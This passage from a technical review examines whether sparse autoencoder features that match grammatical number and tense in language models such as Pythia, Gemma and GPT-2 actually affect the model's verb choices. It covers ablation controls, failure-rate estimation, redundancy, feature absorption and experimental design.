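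Tumurchuluun and colleagues also conclude that the English features transfer to the German past and present. The present-tense result doesn't support this well. In layer 16, doubling the features raised accuracy from 0.61 to 0.71, but scaling them down to a tenth also raised it, to 0.72. If the features promoted the present tense in German, weakening them should have lowered accuracy. A general disturbance that happens to favour the right answers would fit these results better, and they include no random control to rule this out.

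Multiple-choice scores are also hard to interpret because the model answers with a letter. An intervention can change the score by affecting how the model processes the options or which letter it favours, without affecting how it inflects verbs. Measuring the next-token margin between "barked" and "barks" after "Yesterday, the dog" would avoid this problem.

The researchers first inserted a publicly available autoencoder into layers 15 and 16 without changing any features. Its reconstruction error alone reduced accuracy on the three English tenses to between 0.09 and 0.14, far below the one in three expected from guessing. They had to train their own autoencoder, with a smaller error, before they could test any features.

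### Switching the model to a past-tense task

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied groups of features that activate together across the layers of Gemma-2-2B. They gave the model tasks such as naming a country's capital, translating a word or giving the past tense of a verb. They then ablated the group for the task in the prompt and amplified the group for a different task. The model switched to the new task 93% of the time for facts about countries and 98% of the time for translation, but never when the new task was the past tense.

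That failure is limited evidence about tense. Switching to synonyms or antonyms also failed every time, so the problem isn't specific to grammar. When the researchers kept the past-tense task and switched the verb, the model gave the new verb's past tense in 61% of cases. The task group may also respond to the instruction to produce a past tense, which is different from marking a verb as past in an ordinary sentence.

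### Minimal pairs for tense

Minimal pairs can test tense as easily as number. One informal experiment on Pythia-70M used ten pairs of beginnings such as "While the teacher was talking, the student" and "While the teacher is talking, the student". The next verb should be in the past tense after the first and in the present tense after the second. The experimenter measured the preference between past and present forms over 123 verbs for which each form is a single token.

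The experimenter ranked about 590,000 features by their estimated effect. They then kept the highest-ranked features at their values from the "was" sentence and gave all the others their values from the "is" sentence, a method often called resample ablation. About 1,000 features were enough to restore the model's full preference for the past tense.

With only around ten features in the set, however, performance dropped sharply, and the model favoured the present tense. Two features in the first layer caused the drop, one that fires on "was" and one that fires mainly on "is". Adding two more first-layer features that fire on the same two words eliminated the drop.

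Pythia has two features that both fire on "was", and keeping one without the other pushes the model towards the wrong tense. Their activation patterns look alike, so they would probably get similar match scores. The experimenter suspects that the two are highly correlated, but did not test this. If they are, one would almost never be active without the other in normal text, and later layers may respond unpredictably when it is. The push towards the wrong tense disappeared when the experimenter set the excluded features to zero instead of swapping them, which suggests that it depends on mixing values from the two sentences.

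The experiment can't separate tense from vocabulary, because the only clue to tense in each sentence is the word "was" or "is". A model could pass by preferring past forms whenever "was" appears earlier. Sentences that contain both words, such as "While the teacher who is new was talking, the student", would make that shortcut less reliable, as attractors do in tests of agreement.

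## How often matching features fail

No study yet gives a usable failure rate for grammatical features. Researchers have found near-perfect matches with no visible effect and a few matches with large effects, but nobody has counted both in one unbiased sample. The reported counts depend heavily on how researchers define a feature, a match and a failure.

### What goes into the rate

The failure rate is the share of matching features that fail the causal test. To calculate it, a researcher has to fix three things before measuring any effects:

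- Which features count. These are all the features in a named dictionary that score above a set match threshold on a set list of sentences, or a random sample of them.
- The intervention. For grammatical number, a good choice is to swap the feature's value between the members of each pair at every token where the two values differ, in sentences that played no part in the matching.
- The control. A feature passes only if its effect in the predicted direction exceeds 95% of the effects of random edits of the same size at the same tokens.

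Let $M$ be the set of matching features, $E_j$ the average shift that feature $j$ produces in the predicted direction, and $c_j$ the level that 95% of its random edits stay below. The failure rate is

$$F = \frac{\#\{j \in M : E_j \le c_j\}}{\#M}$$

A fixed cut-off can't replace the random-vector control. In Solinsky and Pakhomov's test of query vectors, 89% of the features fell short of the cut-off, but so did 88% of the random vectors.

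The measured rate also includes the test's own mistakes. About 5% of the features that the model doesn't use will pass by luck, and the test will miss some features that the model does use. If $\pi$ is the true share of unused features and $\beta$ is the share of used features that the test misses, then

$$F = 0.95\,\pi + \beta\,(1 - \pi)$$

With $\pi$ = 0.60 and $\beta$ = 0.20, the measured rate is 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65, slightly above the true 0.60.

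### One set of features, four rates

The table describes ten invented plural features. "Shift" is the change in the preference margin, in the predicted direction, when an experimenter swaps the feature. The last column gives the threshold that the shift must exceed when the random edits match the feature in size. If the random edits instead use any features in the dictionary, most of which are inactive, the threshold is only 0.02 for all ten.

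| Feature | Cliff's delta | Shift | Level to beat, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| F | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| G | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| H | 0.78 | 0 | 0.08 |
| I | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| J | 0.72 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose also that B, D and G are near-copies of one another, and that swapping all three together shifts the margin by 0.60, against a matched control of 0.30. The same ten features then give four different failure rates:

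| Match threshold | Control | Features tested | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any random features | singly | E, H, J | 3/10 = 30% |
| 0.7 | matched | singly | B, D, E, G, H, I, J | 7/10 = 70% |
| 0.9 | matched | singly | B, D, E | 3/5 = 60% |
| 0.7 | matched | near-copies together | E, H, I, J | 4/10 = 40% |

Testing near-copies together avoids failing a feature just because another one does the same job. But it can also pass a feature that has no effect, as H would if the experimenter added it to the group.

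This choice can matter a lot in a real network. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a language model with logical operations built into one of its sublayers. One unit distinguished function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating its output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of natural-log probability). But removing the function/content direction from the layer's output raised the model's loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. These were not sparse features, and removing a direction also removes everything else that points that way. The direction test therefore shows that the model uses the information, but not that it uses that particular unit.

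Near-copies of a feature also change the failure rate, because each copy is counted separately. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split single features into several, because pairs such as 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829 had almost the same effects on later features. If a dictionary has one used and one unused plural feature, the failure rate is 50%. If the autoencoder splits the used one into three features that all pass, the rate falls to 25%, although the language model hasn't changed.

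### The grammatical studies side by side

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests grammar causally but doesn't give a failure rate for matching features, because it selects features by their effects. It builds 32,000 agreement prompts from ten templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words, in every combination of singular and plural. It first ranks features by how much ablating them worsens predictions on Wikipedia text. It then builds a set from the top 50, adding at each step the feature whose edit most increases the preference for the other verb form.

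*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses ordinary model units instead of sparse features. For each phenomenon, the researchers used half of the BLiMP pairs to find the most responsive units, ablated them all at once, and measured accuracy on the other half. The effect reached 20.91% in a Gemma model and 12.72% in a Mistral model, but only 0.76% in a DeepSeek model. The experiment did not measure the effect of any single unit.

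The table sets these beside the earlier studies.

| Study | Unit tested | How selected | Number tested | Number failing | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solinsky and Pakhomov, Pythia embedding | feature | match score, then gradient | not reported | not reported (8 passed) | preference over 367 verb pairs |
| Solinsky and Pakhomov, Gemma and Llama embeddings | feature | none, all tested | 49,152 | 49,145 | same |
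| Hardy and Padó | feature set for one phenomenon in one model | match score | 78 | 77 | sentence log-probability, three criteria |
| Menon and colleagues, ordinary autoencoder | feature | match score | one per part of speech (6) | 6 | word classes in generated text |
| Jing and colleagues, past tense and linking verbs | set of three features, amplified or ablated | match score | 4 | 3 | GPT-4o's comparison of two texts |
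| Brinkmann and colleagues | feature | influence on a probe | not reported | not reported | probe's label for a translation |
| *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* | set of ordinary units | response to BLiMP pairs | no count per unit | no count per unit | BLiMP accuracy |
| Marks, Hanna, Tumurchuluun and their colleagues; *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | feature or feature set | effect on the model | not applicable | not applicable | various |

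The three rows with a match score and both counts can't be combined into a meaningful failure rate, although they total 86 failures in 88 tests (98%). Hardy and Padó ran 78 of those tests, each on a whole set of features for one phenomenon. A set can fail because one of its features disturbs grammatical sentences, even if another works as predicted. Menon and colleagues' six tests come from an artificial grammar, and Jing and colleagues' measure could easily miss a real effect.

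Hardy and Padó's failure rate also depends on which of their criteria count. If the ablation only has to raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than the random control does, 19 of the 78 tests fail (24%). If it must also leave grammatical sentences unaffected, 71 fail (91%). When all three criteria apply, 77 fail (99%). Even then, each set has four chances to pass, one in each of the layers tested.

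The other rows can't give a failure rate either. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov's exhaustive search didn't filter features by match, and the studies in the last row chose features by their effect.

No published study seems to draw matching grammatical features at random and report how many fail. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) has the nearest design, though it doesn't study grammar. It draws 100 features per layer from those that meet three criteria for a clear meaning. It pairs each with a feature that fails the criteria but fires on the same prompt and has a direction within 5% of the same length. It then counts how often ablating the meaningful feature changes the score of that feature's associated word more than ablating its partner does.

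A feature with no special effect still wins about half the time, so this win rate doesn't directly give the failure rate. If every feature with a special effect wins, a win rate of 80% would imply that 40% of the features have no special effect.

### Three audits outside grammar

The best counts of individual features concern features for single words. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that in 178 of 208 layers, ablating such features lowered their word's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) significantly more than ablating control features did. The failure rate for layers was therefore 14%. The rate for individual features may differ, because a layer can pass even if only some of its features have this effect.

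For Llama-3.1-8B, the study also gives results for 2,872 individual features, and the failure rate depends almost entirely on the rule:

| What counts as passing | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| A layer's features lower the logit significantly more than controls do | 1 of 32 layers (3%) |
| Ablating the feature lowers the logit at all | 12% of features |
| Ablating the feature changes the logit by more than 0.1 | 30% of features |
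| Ablating the feature more than doubles the word's rank number | 98% of features |

The last rule uses a prediction read directly from the edited layer, so later layers don't affect it. It also ignores small changes among the top few ranks. The 12% figure is probably too low, because a feature with no real effect would still lower the logit about half the time by chance. On that assumption, about 23% of the features have no real effect.

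The failure rate also varies with the kind of word. Across six models and 26,594 features, the share that changed the logit by 0.1 or less was 42% for numbers, 62% for function words (the closest of these to grammar) and 87% for ordinary nouns.

The effect of ablating a feature also varies with the autoencoder. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, ablating a feature lowered its word's logit by an average of 0.152 when the autoencoder kept 25 features active, but by only 0.036 when it kept 100. The researchers also compared features for the same word in two differently trained autoencoders, counting how many later layers each ablation disrupted. The two counts were close for 93% of code and mathematics words but for only 29% of function words. A failure rate for grammatical features would therefore reflect the autoencoder as much as the language model, and might not hold for another autoencoder for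 the same model.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, audited a toy model that compresses 32 known features into eight numbers and represents 22 of them well. For each of the 22, Bal ablated the autoencoder feature with the most similar direction. In a deliberately degraded autoencoder, 17 of the 22 ablations had no effect, because the chosen feature never fired when the known feature was present.

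The abstract describes this result as a 77% failure rate among features that pass a similarity threshold of 0.90, but the paper identifies only one of the 17 as passing it. When Bal retrained the autoencoders and applied the threshold, 3 of 18 matches failed in the degraded autoencoder and 2 of 22 failed in a well-trained one. In a published autoencoder for GPT-2, with a looser threshold of 0.5, 1 of 7 failed. That is 14%, but with so few features the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 51%.

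These failures wouldn't count toward the failure rate as defined here, because Bal matched features by direction, and a feature that never fires when its category is present can't match that category by activation. The audit is a good reason to score matches by activation, but not an estimate of how often such matches fail. It also shows that the result can depend on the choice of intervention. All five failed matches in the retrained toy autoencoders had strong, selective effects when Bal pushed the model along their directions, so they fail an ablation test but pass an amplification test.

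The third audit tests whether a better match makes failure less likely. In *From Correlation to Cause*, each feature fires for one name in the indirect-object task, where GPT-2 must name the recipient. The selectivity ratio is the feature's average activation when its name is the answer, divided by its average when the same name is the giver. Among the ten most selective features, this ratio correlated at −0.56 with the drop in the name's margin after ablation. The feature for "Sid" had a ratio of 322 and a drop of 0.34, while the feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and a drop of 1.16.

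Ten features are too few to establish a negative relationship. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.11, and without the two most selective features the correlation shrinks to −0.24. The paper states that the three most selective features had the three smallest effects, but in its table the least selective feature, for "Dan", had a smaller effect than the third most selective, for "Adam". All ten ablations lowered the margin, by 0.30 to 1.16, so none of the features failed if any reduction counts as success. The result suggests that testing only the best matches could make the failure rate look too high or too low.

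### A study that would give a usable rate

Subject-verb number is the best place to start, because the sentences and measures already exist. One workable design has five steps:

1. Divide the nouns, verbs and sentence templates into two halves. Use the first half to score every feature in one layer's dictionary, and publish the number that pass a Cliff's delta of 0.7 in either direction.
2. Draw a random sample of those features without looking at gradients or effects.
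3. Swap each sampled feature between the singular and plural members of 100 new pairs, in both directions, keeping the reconstruction error. Measure the margin over many verbs.
4. Repeat each swap with 99 random edits of the same size at the same tokens. The feature passes if no more than four of them shift the average margin as far in the predicted direction.
5. Score the match again on the new pairs, so that readers can separate features that match but have no effect from features that matched the first sentences by luck.

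The prompts in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* suggest another check. Changing only the distractor, as from "The dogs near the car" to "The dogs near the cars", doesn't change the correct verb. Replacing a subject-number feature's value on the first prompt with its value on the second should therefore have little effect on the model's verb preference.

The sample size depends on the margin of error $e$ and the number of matching features $N$ in the dictionary. For a 95% confidence interval,

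$$n_0 = \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{e^2} \qquad\qquad n = \frac{n_0}{1 + (n_0 - 1)/N}$$

where $p$ is the expected failure rate. Since nobody knows it, the safe choice is $p$ = 0.5, which requires the most features. For a margin of five percentage points, $n_0$ = 3.84 × 0.25/0.0025, or about 385 features. The second formula reduces this number when the dictionary contains few matches.

| Margin of error | Very many matches | 1,000 matches | 300 matches |
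|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 88 | 73 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 278 | 169 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 517 | 235 |

These numbers apply to the measured rate $F$. Estimating the true share of unused features requires a larger sample, because correcting for the test's mistakes also magnifies the sampling error. If the test misses 20% of used features, a margin of 5 points grows to 6.7, and getting back to 5 requires 683 features instead of 385. Researchers could estimate how many used features the test misses by scaling down the swaps for features with known effects and checking how often the test still detects those features.

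The study also needs a larger sample to show whether better matches fail less often. Comparing three bands of Cliff's delta, each with a 10-point margin of error, would take up to 97 features per band, or 291 in all. The single-word results differ so much between autoencoders that at least two autoencoders for the same model should each get a full sample.

With 385 features, 100 pairs, two directions and 100 edits per swap (the feature's own and 99 random ones), the study needs 7.7 million runs of the model, which is manageable. An exhaustive search of Llama's 32,768 embedding features, like Solinsky and Pakhomov's, would take about 6.6 million runs with the same number of pairs.

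After testing the features one at a time, the researchers could swap all the matching features at once with little extra work. If most features fail alone but the joint swap changes the model's prediction from "are" to "is", the single-feature failure rate overstates how much of the matching information the model doesn't use.

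## Why a matching feature can fail

Suppose a feature fires on nearly every plural noun and stays off on singular ones, but swapping its value on "dogs" leaves the preference between "are" and "is" unchanged. The model may not use the feature, may use it alongside several copies, or may use it in a way the test can't detect. Further experiments can often distinguish these possibilities because each would produce different results.

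### Nothing reads the feature

Each later part of the network responds to only some directions in the activation vector. If no later part responds to a feature's direction, changing the feature has no effect downstream.

A matching feature could fail because it is a vestige, left over from an earlier stage of training. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, suggest this about some attention heads, which may matter early in training and remain after the model finds another way to do the same job. Pythia would be a good model for checking whether this happens to features, because its developers published versions from many stages of training. If a feature is a vestige, removing it should change the verb the model predicts in an early version but not in the final one.

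There is some evidence that later layers do not use every feature. In Pythia, some features that mark plural nouns do not affect the verb, and Brinkmann and colleagues observed features that influenced a probe but not the translation. These observations show only that the measured output did not depend on those features. A plural feature might still affect a later pronoun.

An experimenter can test whether the model uses a matching feature by swapping the feature and recording the probabilities of all possible next words at every later token. If these probabilities change no more than they do under random edits of the same size, the model probably does not use the feature in those sentences. If "they" becomes less likely but "are" does not, the model uses the feature for something other than verb agreement.

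Looking only for effects on later sparse features is less reliable. Solinsky and Pakhomov found some "mystery" features that affected the verb but had no strong link to any other feature in their diagrams, so the autoencoders evidently miss some of the ways a feature can act.

### Other features carry the same information

If several features mark the same noun as plural, removing one may change nothing because the others remain. The toy example below has three features, A, B and C, that are on for plural nouns and off for singular ones. The percentages show how far each edit moves the model towards the other verb form.

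| What the model needs for a plural verb | Remove A from "dogs" | Add A to "dog" | Remove B from "dogs" | Remove A and B from "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or C (it ignores A) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Any one of the three | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Any two of the three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Removing A has no effect in the top three rows, although the model ignores A only in the first. When any one feature is enough, adding A to a singular noun shows that A matters. When the model needs any two features, adding or removing A alone has no effect, and only the joint removal shows that A matters. Pythia's embedding layer has eight plural features, so it could easily contain such combinations.

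Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, propose another test for redundancy, which they call downstream rescue. The experimenter makes an edit early in the network that disrupts both the feature and the behaviour, then restores only the feature further along. The rescue score is the share of the damage that this repairs:

$$\text{rescue} = \frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{edited}}}{m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{edited}}}$$

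Each $m$ is an average over sentences. If the margin is 2.0 in the intact model, 0.4 after the early edit and 1.6 after the restoration, the score is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. A feature with redundant copies can score high even if removing it does nothing, because the early edit has disabled the copies too. Che and Li therefore take the larger of the removal and rescue effects as evidence of use. Both measures can still miss a feature that works only in combination, as in the "any two" row.

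The best candidates for copies of each other are 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829, the two plural features in Pythia's first layer, which Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect are one feature. They suspect the same of two plural-verb features, 5:attn:966 and 5:attn:993, which were always active together.

However, 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829 each promoted plural verbs when the researchers set it on a singular noun, where the other was presumably too low to mask its effect. Masking could still occur when a feature is removed, and the amount may depend on the removal method. Suppose the two features' directions have length one and a dot product of 0.8, and both features measure 3.0 on "dogs". Removing everything along one direction lowers the other feature's measured value by 2.4, to 0.6. An ordinary ablation may leave more of the shared plural information in place. Removing each feature alone and then both together,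 with both methods, would show how much one compensates for the loss of the other.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* shows that components chosen by their response can matter as a group. For each of 67 syntactic phenomena, the researchers selected the 1% of ordinary units whose activations at the last token differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, roughly 700 to 1,300 units per model. The selection was stable, since the sets chosen from two halves of the data overlapped by 63 to 95%, depending on the phenomenon, compared with about 1% by chance.

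Across seven models, setting the selected units to zero reduced accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. Large drops in Gemma and Mistral account for more than half of that average, and four of the other models lost only 3.9 to 5.5 points. Phenomena with more stable sets of selected units did not show larger drops, so a reliable response was a poor guide to how much zeroing the units would reduce accuracy.

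The sets selected for different kinds of agreement, such as "the dogs are" and "these dogs", shared 15 to 23% of their units with each other on average, but only 6 to 8% with the sets for other phenomena. So these models seem to use some of the same units for different kinds of agreement.

I would not treat the accuracy drops as proof of redundancy, because a few important units could be responsible for the whole effect. Removing the units one at a time as well, which was not done, would help distinguish these cases. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the single effects, the units can compensate for the loss of one another. If one unit accounts for nearly all of the joint effect, most of the others contribute little.

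### The feature records what the model has read

A feature that tells the network "the last word was a plural noun" has a different job from one that makes a plural verb more likely. The input and output scores of Arad and colleagues capture roughly this difference. Both use the 20 tokens that a feature's direction points to most strongly. The input score is the share of its top activating tokens among those 20. The output score depends on the highest-ranked of the 20 after amplification, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

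$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p \;-\; \text{the same quantity without amplification}$$

Features in the middle layers tended to have low input and output scores, and about 60% of all features had output scores below 0.01. One feature that fired on other words but promoted "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

The output score helped identify features that were effective for steering. Without selection, amplifying a feature produced its associated words about 0.5 to 0.6 times per short text. Among features with output scores of at least 0.9, the rate rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no real difference.

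But features that record the input can still affect the output. One layer 3 feature that fired on forms of "have" had an input score of 0.91 and an output score of 0.13. When Arad and colleagues amplified it, the model wrote "I believe the answer been found so far", as though "have" or "has" had just appeared. Similarly, strongly amplifying the feature for "primary" made the model repeat "school".

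A plural-noun feature with a low output score may still be part of the agreement mechanism. One can test this by swapping the feature on the noun and checking whether a later plural-verb feature and the verb itself change. If the later feature changes but the verb doesn't, the signal is lost or outweighed near the output. If neither changes, the feature is probably not part of this mechanism, or other copies of it compensate for the swap.

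### Concept features and function features

Some features may support an operation whose result depends on the sentence. Hoang and colleagues distinguish features tied to a fixed piece of information, such as a country, from features tied to a function, such as copying an earlier word. A copying feature should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so we should not expect its effects to point in the same direction across prompts.

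They tested this at one layer of Gemma-2-2B by removing the same feature in many contexts and comparing how the output scores changed. Across four tasks and three autoencoders, they selected 239 function features, counting a feature again when it appeared in more than one task. Only 80 produced a pattern they could classify. Of these, 74 had diffuse effects, three had effects along one shared direction, and three within a small set of directions.

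Even the features for factual information rarely had one consistent effect. Among those with enough data, 5 of 7,715 features in one autoencoder showed a single shared direction, as did 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in the third. Between 14% and 36% showed some simpler pattern, usually spread over several directions.

The function features still mattered as a group. In a task where the model had to learn labels for groups of words from the prompt, removing nine of these features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, compared with 93.6% for the matched controls.

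None of these tasks tested grammar, but a feature that marks a noun as the subject, whatever its number, could behave like a function feature by helping the model copy the subject's number to the verb. Removing it might lower log P(are) − log P(is) by 0.8 after "The dogs near the car" and raise it by 0.8 after "The dog near the cars". These changes average to zero, so the feature seems to have no effect. But if the experimenter instead measures the correct verb's log-probability minus the incorrect verb's, the difference falls by 0.8 in both sentences.

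Measuring the effect separately for each type of sentence would reveal this kind of cancellation. A feature that the rest of the model does not use should have no effect in any of them.

### The category is spread out or absorbed

An autoencoder is trained to use few active features, and this can distort how it represents a general category. Suppose the plural direction is (1, 0), a direction for children is (0, 1), and the word "children" has the vector (1, 1). The autoencoder can represent this vector with two features, each with an activation of 1, or it can learn a single feature for "children" with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and an activation of 1.41. Both versions rebuild the vector almost exactly, but the second needs only one active feature.

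In the second version, the "children" feature carries the plural information for that word, and the general plural feature stays off. Researchers call this feature absorption. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that fires on 95% of such words but misses an arbitrary 5%.

A plural feature with gaps of this kind could still have a Cliff's delta of 0.95. It would fail a causal test on the words it misses but could pass on the others. Complete absorption therefore explains an overall failure only if the test nouns are among the words the feature misses.

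Partial absorption better fits a feature that matches perfectly but fails the causal test. In simulations, *A is for Absorption* (2024) found cases where the general feature still fired alongside the specific one, but very weakly. This could happen even when the specific feature appeared without the general one in 5% of its occurrences. Suppose a plural feature has an activation of 0.1 on every plural noun in the test and 0 on every singular one. Its Cliff's delta is 1, the maximum. But if the specific features carry the other 90% of the plural information, ablating this feature removes only 10%.

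Hardy and Padó suggest that their search for error detectors may have failed because of absorption, because their sensitivity score missed the right features, or because the information is distributed over several layers. Their main evidence for absorption is that even the highest-scoring feature usually affected grammatical sentences too. This is weak evidence, because a feature for a common word or for general fluency would also affect them.

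A more direct test compares the feature with the average difference between the activation vectors of plural and singular nouns. This difference includes plural information from every feature and from the reconstruction error. If editing along it changes the verb but editing the feature doesn't, the vector encodes number but the feature captures too little of it. To test for absorption, the experimenter can check whether nouns that activate the plural feature weakly or not at all have word-specific features that point partly in the plural direction. If they do, swapping those features should change the verb.

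Che and Li made a similar comparison for features that distinguish names familiar to the model from unfamiliar ones. A sparse feature and an average-difference direction with the same label behaved differently under the same tests. The average-difference directions also behaved differently across models. Adding the direction had a strong effect in a Llama model and removing it a weak one, while in a Gemma model adding it had a weak effect and removing it a stronger one. A single failed edit along such a direction therefore doesn't show that the category is absent.

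### The feature reflects regularities in the text

Some features may exist because text is repetitive, not because the model has learned anything about grammar. The main evidence is that Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders for an untrained copy of Pythia-70M explained about as much variance as their autoencoders for the trained model, which explained 80 to 90% in almost every part of the network.

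An autoencoder with thousands of features can learn the vectors of common words and rebuild them well, even when the network is untrained and assigns each word a vector of random numbers. This works because a word such as "dogs" starts with the same random vector every time it appears, and a small number of words make up most of any text.

Solinsky and Pakhomov estimate that their kind of autoencoder could explain at most 6.35% of the variance if its input vectors were truly random each time. This limit is too low, because keeping the 32 largest of 512 random numbers explains about 32%. But 32% is far below what the autoencoders achieved, so their conclusion holds. The vectors are predictable because the text is predictable, and training did not make them more predictable.

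The researchers did not report match scores for the untrained model, so this comparison doesn't show that the plural features in the trained model are artefacts. At the embedding layer of an untrained model, "dogs" and "lamps" have unrelated vectors, so a feature that covers hundreds of plural nouns is unlikely to arise. But a feature that covers a few common ones could arise by accident and pass a match test with a short word list.

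A failed ablation doesn't show whether a feature matched by accident or is a plural feature that the model learned but no longer uses. To separate these cases, researchers can run the same match filter on autoencoders for the trained and untrained models, using nouns that weren't used to choose the features. If 300 features pass in the trained model and 20 in the untrained one, repetitive text can account for only a small share of the matches. If the two numbers are similar, the match score is probably at fault.

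### The test missed the effect

The feature may also act at a token or in a layer that the experimenter didn't test, or its effect may have the opposite sign from the one the experimenter predicted.

The type of sentence also matters. Pythia uses the feature 4:attn:429 to promote plural verbs only when other words separate the subject from the verb, so a test on "The dogs" would miss its role. Kumon and Yanaka saw a similar pattern when they amplified three attention heads in Pythia-1B. All the improvements in subject-verb agreement came from sentences with a distracting noun in a prepositional phrase or relative clause. This doesn't prove that the heads do nothing in simpler sentences, because performance on those may have been too good to improve.

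Timkey and Linzen show how much the outcome can depend on the measure. They studied four attention heads in GPT-2 small that specialize in attending from a verb to its subject. In "The woman by the window is", they forced these heads to attend only to "window" and measured the effect on the model's prediction of the next word, where "amused" suits the woman and "dusty" suits the window.

Their subject preference is 1 if the model behaves as it does after "The woman is" and 0 if it behaves as it does after "The window is". The intervention reduced it from 0.94 to 0.72 on average, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. To test whether the choice of heads mattered, the researchers repeatedly resampled the sentences and compared the four heads with four random ones. On the two-word measure, the random heads had the larger effect in 12.3% of the samples, which is too often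 to rule out chance. On a second measure, which uses the probabilities of all next words, the random heads had the larger effect in 3.5% of samples, below the usual 5% limit.

The heads therefore had a clear effect on only one of the two measures. This suggests that an experimenter who measures only "is" and "are" could miss an effect that shows up over many verbs. The result doesn't establish that one measure is better, though. The difference between 12.3% and 3.5% is modest, and the experiment used only 48 sentences, two of which the researchers excluded from the two-word measure.

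The result can also depend on how the experimenter writes the new value into the model. Che and Li took 147 of the agreement features that Marks and colleagues had labelled in Pythia-70M and tested them together at the last token, with new nouns. One method adds the requested change along each feature's direction. The other adjusts the activation vector until the autoencoder encodes it with the requested feature values. Both made the intended verb more likely than the alternative on almost all sentence pairs, but the first came much closer to reproducing the full natural difference between singular and plural sentences and gave a stronger rescue effect. Matching the feature values more exactly did not make the edit more effective, because later layers take the activation vector as input, not the autoencoder's feature values.

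An edit can also be weaker or stronger than the experimenter intended. To change the autoencoder's reading of one Gemma feature by a given amount, Che and Li had to move the vector about 3.5 times that amount along the feature's direction. Without this correction, the reading would have changed by less than a third of the intended amount.

A positive control is the best protection against these problems. Before testing the candidate, the experimenter runs the same procedure on a feature with a known effect, such as Pythia's plural feature we:97. If the procedure misses that effect, a null result for the candidate is only weak evidence that the candidate has no effect. Che and Li used a direction known to make models refuse requests as a positive control. Their method detected its effect at natural strengths, which makes the weak results for the name features more convincing.

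### What a failure permits

There is a danger in having so many explanations. A researcher could excuse any failed feature by saying that a copy must be doing its work, which would make the claim impossible to disprove. Each explanation should therefore lead to an experiment that can fail. A sensible order is to begin with the largest edit and narrow it down, after the positive control has worked:

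| Edit | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation vector on "dogs" | No change in the verb | Wrong token or layer |
| Swap all matching features | No change, although swapping the whole vector works | The information is in other features or the reconstruction error |
| Swap all matching features except the candidate | Same change as with the candidate included | The candidate is unread or redundant |
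| Add the candidate alone to "dog" | The verb becomes plural | The candidate is redundant |

If the last edit also does nothing, the candidate may still work in combination with other matching features. To test this, the experimenter can remove small groups of those features with and without the candidate and compare the results. If including the candidate never makes a difference across several sentence types and many verbs, the model probably doesn't use it for agreement.

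A single failed ablation is evidence only that the model doesn't need this feature, at this token and layer, to choose the verb in these sentences, not that the model lacks the grammatical category. If the model reliably ranks "are" above "is" after "The dogs near the car", and "is" above "are" after "The dog near the cars", it must carry the subject's number to the last token in some form, whether or not any one sparse feature captures it.
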